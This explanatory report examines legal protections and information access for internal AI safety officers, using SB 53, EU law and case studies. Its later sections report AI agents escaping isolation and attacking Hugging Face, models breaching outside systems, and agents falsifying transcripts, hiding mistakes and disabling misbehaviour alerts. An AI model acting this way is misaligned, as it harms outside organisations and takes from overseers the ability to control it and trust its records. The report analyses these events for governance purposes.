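# Legal protections and information access for internal AI safety and risk officers

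## What internal safety and risk officers do and what they need to know

An internal AI safety or risk officer is an employee of an AI company whose assigned job is to assess, challenge or approve the company's decisions on grounds of risk. Most of these decisions are about whether to continue training a particular model, let staff use it inside the company, or release it. The officer seldom builds the model, and the people who do produce nearly all the evidence about it, including training logs, test scores and notes on what went wrong. Those people usually want the model to be used. An officer can therefore review everything they receive carefully and still approve something they would have stopped if they had known a fact missing from that evidence.

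Banks and investment firms employ similar officers. A chief risk officer (CRO) measures and challenges the risks the firm takes, and a chief compliance officer (CCO) is responsible for its policies for obeying the law. Financial regulators have rules on what these officers may see, who may not mislead them, and when a firm may not punish them. AI law on these points is much newer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have also made promises in their safety frameworks, the published documents that explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models.

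### Who holds these jobs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its officer the Responsible Scaling Officer. The post has existed since the company's first safety framework in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists six duties: proposing changes to the policy, approving development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, checking major contracts against the policy, overseeing its implementation (including whether the work gets enough resources), receiving reports of non-compliance, and making judgement calls on what the policy means. The same officer helps write the rules, applies them and hears complaints that someone has broken them, which is presumably why a complaint about the officer must also go to a board member.

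At OpenAI, several people share the work. A head of preparedness leads the technical strategy and execution of the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to the job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reports that the company later gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a separate committee of leaders from across the company, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs.

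This arrangement may not last. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), published a day later, reports that the company plans to rewrite the framework itself. The plan followed an OpenAI model called Astra coming near the framework's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

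*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, all of which include some provision for accountability. These provisions vary a good deal, and a job title alone reveals little about how much power its holder has.

### Three lines, and three kinds of task

The three lines model, a corporate governance framework published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, helps to classify these officers. It divides the work of managing risk by how far people are from the decision. Schuett (2023) describes the three lines in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The first line makes the product and bears ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. The second line provides expertise to the first, monitors it and challenges it. The third line, internal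 audit, stays out of the company's core operations, checks the other two lines and reports directly to the board of directors. Outside auditors and supervisory authorities are even further from the decision. The model has critics, but most listed companies use it, and it is especially popular in finance.

In an AI company, the training and product teams are the first line, and a head of preparedness or a Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the second. Schuett found little evidence of a third line in public information from 2024. Frontier developers did not seem to have internal audit functions, chief risk officers or board risk committees. He acknowledges that some may have had such structures under other names. Some may also have added them since.

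The first two lines also overlap in practice. The people who develop a model often run its evaluations too (structured tests of what it can do and how it behaves), at least those done at checkpoints during training. Schuett points out that these researchers have strong reasons to move fast and might play down a worrying result without quite meaning to. A second-line officer who relies on those results therefore depends on the people whose work the officer is supposed to challenge.

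The officer's task can be to advise, to approve or to audit, and each calls for different information.

Advisers make recommendations but leave the decision to someone else, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend that a deployment go ahead, or ask for more tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the group has missed something, a well-informed leadership could in principle make up for it.

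An approver must consent before the company can go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer review each Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. They make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Risk Report and governance sections of Anthropic's policy contain no rule for when the chief executive and the officer disagree. An approver needs more information than an adviser does, because usually nobody later in the process will catch what the approver missed.

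An auditor examines how other people reached their decisions. In finance, the chief risk officer reports to the board on how much risk the firm is running, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good. To do more than confirm that procedures were followed, an auditor needs the record of what the officer received and a way to find out what existed but never reached the officer.

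### What each decision requires the officer to see

Four decisions come up again and again, and they rest on different facts.

| Decision | What the officer has to see |
|---|---|
| Continue training | The training plan; the compute used so far and still to come; test results from checkpoints; odd behaviour logged during the run |
| Use the model inside the company | Full evaluation results, including those from failed and discarded runs; the tools and systems the model will be able to reach; the monitoring in place; incidents with this model and its predecessors |
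| Release it | All of the above; tests of the safeguards that outside users will meet; any difference between the version tested and the version shipped |
| Change a safeguard or grant a security exception | What the old measure protected against; who asked for the change and for how long; which earlier approvals assumed the measure was there |

Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, often determines when a new safety assessment is due. METR quotes several such triggers. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment once a model was four times ahead of the last one assessed, in a measure called effective compute, or after six months of further tuning. Naver, a South Korean developer, tests quarterly, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Microsoft tests during the main training phase, after it, and again before deployment.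 An officer therefore needs to know how far a training run has progressed to tell whether an assessment is due.

Whoever approves a model needs to know how it was tested as well as how it scored. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a list, first posted in October 2024, of ways the company fell short of its own rules in the first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late. In its test of autonomy, the company replaced the specified tasks with others it thought better. Tests in one domain did not establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, and it says that its internal report disclosed the missing techniques. An approver especially needs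 to know about such omissions because a model tested without these techniques looks weaker than it is, and the score alone doesn't show whether they were used.

Evidence from failed and discarded training runs is easy to lose. A team may train a model several times, or restart from an earlier checkpoint, and keep the version that behaved well. The discarded versions are still evidence of what the training method can produce. Anthropic's current policy requires a Risk Report to give, for each model it covers, the evaluations, their results and, "as appropriate", the other evidence the company considered. A discarded run would be included only as other evidence, and only if the people drafting the report had thought of it that way.

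Companies' internal use of models needs separate attention because no outsider is watching when it begins. Anthropic covers an internally deployed model in its Risk Reports if it has determined that the model could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models already covered. This includes, at a minimum, any model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale. If the company began using such a model between two reports, the next report explains how it made that decision. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI's framework covers agents deployed only internally when they represent a substantial advance in capability.

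Officers need to know about security exceptions and changed safeguards because an earlier approval may depend on the original safeguards. Suppose a company requires two people to authorise any access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and then waives the rule for a team with a deadline. Anyone who relied on that rule when approving the model should be told. Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe noteworthy departures from earlier safeguards, including temporary ones, but a person who learned of them only from the reports could be months behind. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a more ambitious plan for the stage at which models can automate AI research. The company would collect and centralise logs of all critical development activity, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human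 or AI insiders. An officer who could open those logs would not have to depend on other people's summaries.

Besides documents, officers need time and working access to the model. Even a complete file is of little practical use if it arrives the evening before launch. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives an idea of what serious testing takes. Under the Code, as summarised in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), evaluators should have, as appropriate, a version of the model with few guardrails if one exists, the model's written reasoning, information on its training data, the results of earlier tests, enough computing power and staff, and at least twenty business days before release.

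### An invented case

Suppose a frontier developer has trained a new model and wants its engineers to start using it as a coding agent. Company rules require the officer's approval first. The training lead sends the officer an accurate summary of the test results, but it omits a training run that the team later stopped and discarded. During that run, the model escaped its closed training environment and reached another organisation's computer system. The officer has no reason to suspect that the run exists, asks a few questions about the reported results, and approves.

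The lead may have omitted the run because they feared it would delay approval, or because they suspected it mattered and preferred not to look into it. Or they may have honestly attributed it to a badly configured network, fixed the configuration and moved on. The officer is equally uninformed in all three cases, though a court or regulator would treat them very differently.

### Four legal tools

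Each of four kinds of rule could help this officer, at a different point in the story.

An access right gives the officer access to specified information, staff or systems. With one, the officer could open the training logs directly instead of depending on what the lead chose to include. This is the only tool that helps when the lead omits something in good faith and there is no misconduct to punish. However, training a large model produces far more records than one person can read, and a right to see them all is little use to an officer who does not know which run to look for.

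An anti-deception rule penalises people who mislead or improperly influence an officer or an auditor. It gives the training lead a personal reason to mention the run before anyone asks, and it covers facts the officer would never have thought to request. But such a rule usually depends on what the person knew or intended, so a lead who truly believed the network-fault explanation has probably not broken it. Because everything in this summary was true, the rule could apply only if it extends to silence as well as false statements.

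Suppose now that the officer finds out a week later, withdraws the approval, and is moved to another job. At this stage the officer needs protection against retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm for raising a concern or doing a control job, rather than more access or honesty. This protection doesn't provide information by itself, but an officer who expects to keep the job is more likely to use the information they have.

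The remaining tool is a route for reporting to the board or to a regulator. Even when an officer is fully informed and secure in the job, the chief executive may still decide to go ahead. Only somebody with authority over the chief executive can change that decision, and a reporting route gives that person the facts. But boards also have trouble getting information. Schuett notes that directors from outside the company work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the directors want to hear. If the officer never learned of the discarded run, the board or regulator will get the same incomplete summary the officer did.

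### California's SB 53

The closest American statute to this subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Stricter rules apply to "large" frontier developers, which also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as large. Kodama and Chen, writing three days later, treated Google and Anthropic as subject to the Californian and European rules as well. The difference may be due to how much compute each company has disclosed, and newer models have probably brought more developers under the law.

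SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with SB 53 and the European code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act also bans certain false statements about risk and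 forbids retaliation against some employees who report danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

The penalty falls on the company. A large developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, or makes a prohibited false statement. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

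The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm done in combination with other software where the model made no material contribution. LawAI objects that the single-incident condition could rule out a model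 that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times, and that the definition excludes cyberattacks under human direction, whatever their scale.

A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
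- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The discarded run in the invented case would probably not count as any of these events. Nobody was hurt, nobody took the weights, and no catastrophe followed. The fourth event comes closest because it requires no injury, but a model that found an open connection and used it has not deceived anyone. If the model had disguised its traffic as routine test output, the run might count, and whoever had to decide whether to report it would need the logs that the summary left out. So the training lead most likely has no reason under the Act's incident rule to mention the run to the state. The Act requires the company to report to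 the state and the public, but it does not require an engineer to inform the officer.

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of law. It defines them as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An officer who approves internal use of a model on safety grounds clearly fits that definition. The definition less clearly covers a training lead or an engineer who observed a training run. LawAI thinks it could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk, and expects that a court may have to decide.

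## Cases in which safety information did not reach the people responsible at AI companies

When an officer approves something without knowing an important fact, the right legal remedy depends on who, if anyone, knew it. If someone knew the fact and withheld or misstated it, that is concealment, which anti-deception rules exist to punish. If someone knew it but told nobody who could act on it, because no procedure required them to or because they didn't see why it mattered, an access right or a duty on staff to pass on certain facts would help the officer more. If nobody at the company knew, rules about honesty and access don't help until a person or a monitoring system notices that something has happened.

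OpenAI has the best-documented examples of all three. Several of its former leaders testified under oath in a lawsuit, and the company published a long account of its most serious incident. Other companies may have had similar failures that nobody has described publicly.

### The disputed legal clearance

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review new OpenAI models before release. The main evidence that someone tried to bypass the board comes from a video deposition by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. A court in Oakland, California, heard the deposition in May 2026 in *Musk v. OpenAI*. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded a rival, xAI, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying the company's nonprofit mission.

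Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, testified that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she answered "no". She had also checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's legal chief. She testified that Kwon and Altman gave different accounts, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026).

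Murati's sworn, first-hand testimony is good evidence that Altman's account of the legal advice differed from Kwon's, but weaker evidence that Altman lied. Her "no" is her opinion of Altman's honesty, and the mismatch she found could also have come from a misunderstanding between the two men. A court applying an anti-deception rule would want to know exactly what Kwon had told Altman.

Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI until November 2023, also gave a deposition. According to a press report republished by Sarkari Forms, she accused Altman of dishonesty about the legal department's position on the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. This looks like the same episode. A director would normally learn of such a conversation from someone who took part in it, so her evidence probably adds less than a second direct witness would.

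Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, has gone further than either witness, contending that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert was judging a hypothetical, so his answer is not evidence that the claim is true.

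The replies reported from the trial are mostly about Musk. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI has argued that the suit is mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. It is fair to raise Musk's motives, but they don't establish what Altman told Murati.

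Murati also limited her criticism of Altman, describing her issues with him in Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* as "very much around management". She supported his return after the board dismissed him, and blamed the directors for handling the dismissal badly. Press accounts of her deposition conflict in places, so anyone relying on her exact words needs the transcript. Financial Express reports that she blamed Altman for creating chaos among executives, while Bloomberg Government reports that she blamed Musk.

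### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

When the board removed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She was not under oath on the podcast, but Fortune (2026) reported that jurors in the Musk case later heard from both Toner and McCauley.

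OpenAI gave its fullest answer in March 2024, when it published a summary, but not the full text, of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors. It concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary. The findings about why the directors acted don't directly contradict Toner's claim that they had received inaccurate information about safety processes.

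GPT-4's deployment in India was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft tested the model in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed this.

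Even if every account is accurate, not all of this would be concealment. Many employees must have known that ChatGPT was about to launch, but if no rule required anyone to tell the directors about a new product, they could easily have heard about it last without being deceived. In India, the people with the most direct knowledge worked for another company. Toner's claim about the safety processes is more serious because it involves false information rather than silence. It still matters whether Altman knew the information was wrong or had not checked it.

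A board can also take a long time to act on doubts after they reach it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board dismissed Altman, Bloomberg Government reported.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began as an information problem between teams. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’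 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report describes what its staff had noticed beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test and recognised that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

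The agents' activity then overloaded that service, which went down late on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and let cybersecurity testing resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. So two groups of employees had seen the warning signs, one of them about six weeks earlier, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not have that information.

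OpenAI then failed to detect its agents' activity at the time. The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. A new alert came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

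Part of the trouble seems to have been how OpenAI classified the events. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", and only later as a case of models using unacceptable means to complete hard tasks. A security responder asks how an intruder got in and how to close the gap, while an alignment researcher, whose job is to make models do what their developers intend, would be more interested in how agents with separate tasks had started working together. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and said it was setting severity levels that would trigger escalation and specifying which teams must take part in a response.

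In September the company added a procedure that lets any employee flag suspected misbehaviour for review by safety and alignment teams. An employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A procedure like this would have given the team that noticed the agents in May an obvious place to report them.

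### What the reports leave out

None of these accounts establishes when OpenAI's safety officers first knew about the events. The technical report refers to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders". Its April-to-July chronology lists what the agents did and how the security staff responded, but gives no date on which the head of preparedness or the Safety Advisory Group heard about any of it. OpenAI says that the subsequent investigation and repairs went through its established safety governance processes.

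The outside investigators could not fill this gap. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at its offices for six days in total. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observations made in May. Their scope covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was missing except where the report notes it. METR acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

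Jackson and Ford object in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they would see. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That omission matters most for 27 June, when the on-call staff may have thought the activity was harmless, assumed another team was dealing with it, or felt they had no authority to stop an important test. Each explanation points to a different remedy, and the published record isn't enough to determine which one applies.

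### Dates of the 2026 incidents

Several other incidents became public after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI models reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The first three resulted from misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google has confirmed an incident in one of its own tests. The six OpenAI incidents that Fried and Sabin describe include cases in which models hid mistakes and invented missing data.

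In the table, "by" means that the company knew no later than the day it spoke publicly.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Attack on 11–13 July; warning signs from May | Warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July; its own role in the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
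| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government on 10 September |
| Six further OpenAI incidents | From October 2025 | By 16 September | 16 September |
| Anthropic's first three test breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | By September | September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn what had happened, and at least ten more days to tell the Australian government. The first delay was a failure of detection. During the second, the company knew, but the dates don't show whether its safety officers did. The dates in the Anthropic and Google cases don't show this either. A long gap between an event and its disclosure may mean that nobody noticed, that an engineer noticed and told nobody, or that the responsible officer knew all along and the company was still investigating.

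American law does little to shorten these gaps. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Existing duties apply only when something else goes wrong, such as a leak of personal data or a cybersecurity incident that matters to a public company's investors. The last column therefore partly reflects what each company chose to publish.

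### Which cases an access right or an anti-deception rule could have changed

If Murati's account is right, an anti-deception rule might have applied to Altman's statement, but only if it covered anyone who misleads a colleague in a way that keeps a model from reaching the safety officer. A rule that protected only safety board members from deception could miss this case, because Altman allegedly misled Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not on the safety board as far as her reported testimony shows. A prosecutor or regulator would also have to prove what Altman knew about the legal advice.

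An access right would have avoided that problem. If the safety board had automatically received a list of every planned release, and only the board could remove a model from it, Altman's account of the legal advice would not have affected whether the board saw the model, whether he was lying or mistaken. Directors with a right to the safety board's approval records could have checked what Altman told them against those records. Access rights would have helped less in India, because Microsoft would have held many of the records. OpenAI would have needed a right to them in its contract with Microsoft before it could give its own officers access.

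The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are the strongest case for giving safety officers access to company records. An officer who could read closed security alerts might have found the one from 27 June eleven days before the agents got back onto the internet. The right of access would have had to cover security records as well as "safety incidents", because OpenAI had classified the problem as a security matter. The officer would also have had to choose to look, and might then have agreed with the on-call staff, who had many of the same facts and let the test continue. A rule requiring OpenAI to notify the officer automatically of any unauthorised communication between agents would probably have helped more than a right to search.

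An anti-deception rule would probably have changed nothing in those weeks, because OpenAI does not suggest in its account that one employee misled another. However, the outside investigators did not test that part of the account.

From 8 July until the alert on 19 July, only better monitoring could have alerted an officer to the attack. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay of a known incident is an easy test, since the engineers already know what they are looking for. In a more convincing case in September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error,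 the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The agents can also damage the records an officer depends on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts in a system for catching misbehaviour by models (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A law that punishes people for deceiving an officer does not apply to an AI agent that does so, and an officer with a right to read the logs sees only what the agent left in them. For access to be of much use in such a case, the company has to keep a copy of the logs that its models cannot change.

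## Rights of access to information

An access right has five parts: who holds it, what it covers, whether the holder has to ask, who may refuse, and what happens after a refusal. Legislators often specify only the first two, so rules with almost the same wording can work quite differently in practice.

A right of access can belong to a named officer, a department or an outsider. A department's right also covers the officer's staff and anyone standing in for the officer. Access to computer systems is usually more useful than access to documents or staff, because nobody has selected the records for the officer. Most rules cover only "relevant" information, and if the officer has to ask for it, whoever holds the records usually decides what is relevant.

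A duty on staff to inform the officer covers events that the officer doesn't suspect and so wouldn't ask about, but it depends on the staff who know about them recognising that the duty applies. Few rules specify who may refuse an officer's request for information, but a security team can still decline to open a log. The officer might then withhold approval, complain to the board or ask a regulator to step in. An officer who can do none of these has little means of obtaining information that staff refuse to provide.

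### Three European access clauses

The European Union gives internal control staff rights of access to information in its financial and data protection law. The financial provisions are Article 22 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which sets detailed rules under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, and Article 268 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35, which does the same under Solvency II, the equivalent law for insurers. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation handles personal data.

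| | MiFID II rules, Article 22 | Solvency II rules, Article 268 (as adopted) | GDPR, Article 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | The compliance function | Staff in risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial work | The data protection officer |
| What it covers | "All relevant information" | "Unrestricted access" to all relevant information they need, and contact with any member of staff | Personal data and the operations that use it |
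| Ask or be told | Not specified | The officer may approach staff on their own initiative | The organisation must involve the officer in time in all data protection issues |
| Who may refuse | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What the authorities can do | Fine the firm; national law must set the maximum at €5 million or 10 per cent of turnover, or higher | Take supervisory measures, including a higher capital requirement for serious governance failures | Fine the organisation up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

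Article 22 requires the compliance function to have "the necessary authority, resources, expertise" and access to information. A small investment firm can be excused from some of the article's other conditions, such as keeping compliance staff out of the business they monitor, if it shows that they would be disproportionate. This exemption does not cover the access condition.

In 2020 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, issued guidelines on what access means day to day, which the article does not explain. The guidelines say that firms should give compliance staff access to all relevant databases and records, including recorded telephone calls and electronic messages. The compliance officer should also see audit reports and reports to senior management, and should be able to attend senior management meetings where relevant. A firm that does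 not allow this should explain why in writing. The guidelines are not law in themselves, but firms must make every effort to comply with them.

A written explanation makes a named person responsible for a refusal that might otherwise have been an unanswered email. It also leaves a document that a board member or regulator can later read.

Article 268 adds the right to talk to anyone. This helps when the officer doesn't know which document to request, since an engineer may mention something the team left out of its report. The word "unrestricted" probably adds less than it seems to, because the right of access still covers only relevant information that the officer needs for the job.

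Article 38 of the GDPR comes closest to a duty to inform the data protection officer. The organisation must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all data protection issues, whether or not the officer has asked. The EU's data protection regulators recommend in their guidelines that organisations pass on all relevant information in good time, invite the officer to management meetings, and consult the officer promptly after a data breach. They also consider it good practice to record why the organisation rejected the officer's advice. The duty depends on someone recognising that an issue involves data protection.

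Each of the three clauses places a duty on the firm, which a regulator enforces, but none gives the officer a procedure for forcing a colleague to hand something over. If an officer needs a log within days, the clauses are useful mainly for persuading whoever is refusing, since the firm could be fined much later.

### What European regulators found about data protection officers

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities in the European Economic Area examined how organisations treated their data protection officers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024, based on more than 17,000 questionnaire replies. Most respondents reported that the organisation consulted the officer and provided enough information and resources to do the job.

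The authorities also found that some organisations still had no officer, even though the law required one. Others gave their officer too little time, money or training, did not assign all the tasks the law sets out for the role, or gave the officer other jobs that created a conflict of interest. Some officers did not report regularly to the highest level of management, although the GDPR expects them to.

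The results are some evidence that a legal right to be involved can become normal practice across thousands of organisations. But they rely largely on what officers and their employers chose to report, and officers cannot report projects they were never told about. An officer who had seen every document but one would still report having "sufficient information". To measure what officers were not shown, the regulators would have needed to compare the officers' files with the organisations' records, which is much more work than a questionnaire.

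In 2021, Luxembourg's data protection authority fined several organisations under the GDPR after auditing how they treated their data protection officers. Some of the fines were for failing to involve the officers adequately.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the closest equivalent for AI officers. Under Commitment 8, signatories define who oversees systemic risks (the large-scale risks of the most capable models), who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. A signatory can meet the commitment by, for example, giving the monitoring role to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.

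The signatory's management must then oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with such a responsibility. The Code lists four kinds: people, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge".

This access right covers many people but is loosely defined. Its holders range from the board's risk committee to operational teams, which certainly include an officer who approves models, and its scope depends on what is appropriate to the risks. The Code does not specify whether the officer can open training logs directly, who must share what without being asked, or what should happen if a research team refuses. It treats information as a resource that management allocates, like staff, and in most companies the people who allocate resources also want the model released. The same chapter is much more exact about what model evaluators should get.

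Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the Code also leaves companies free to decide how to staff and structure the assurance role. A signatory could therefore give its internal auditors broad access or very little, and argue either way that the arrangement suited its risks.

The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with their legal duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not mention internal officers or their access to information.

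So a signatory that keeps information from its risk officer weakens its main evidence of compliance with the Act, though it does not breach a separate legal duty to that officer. The European Commission could pursue this, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

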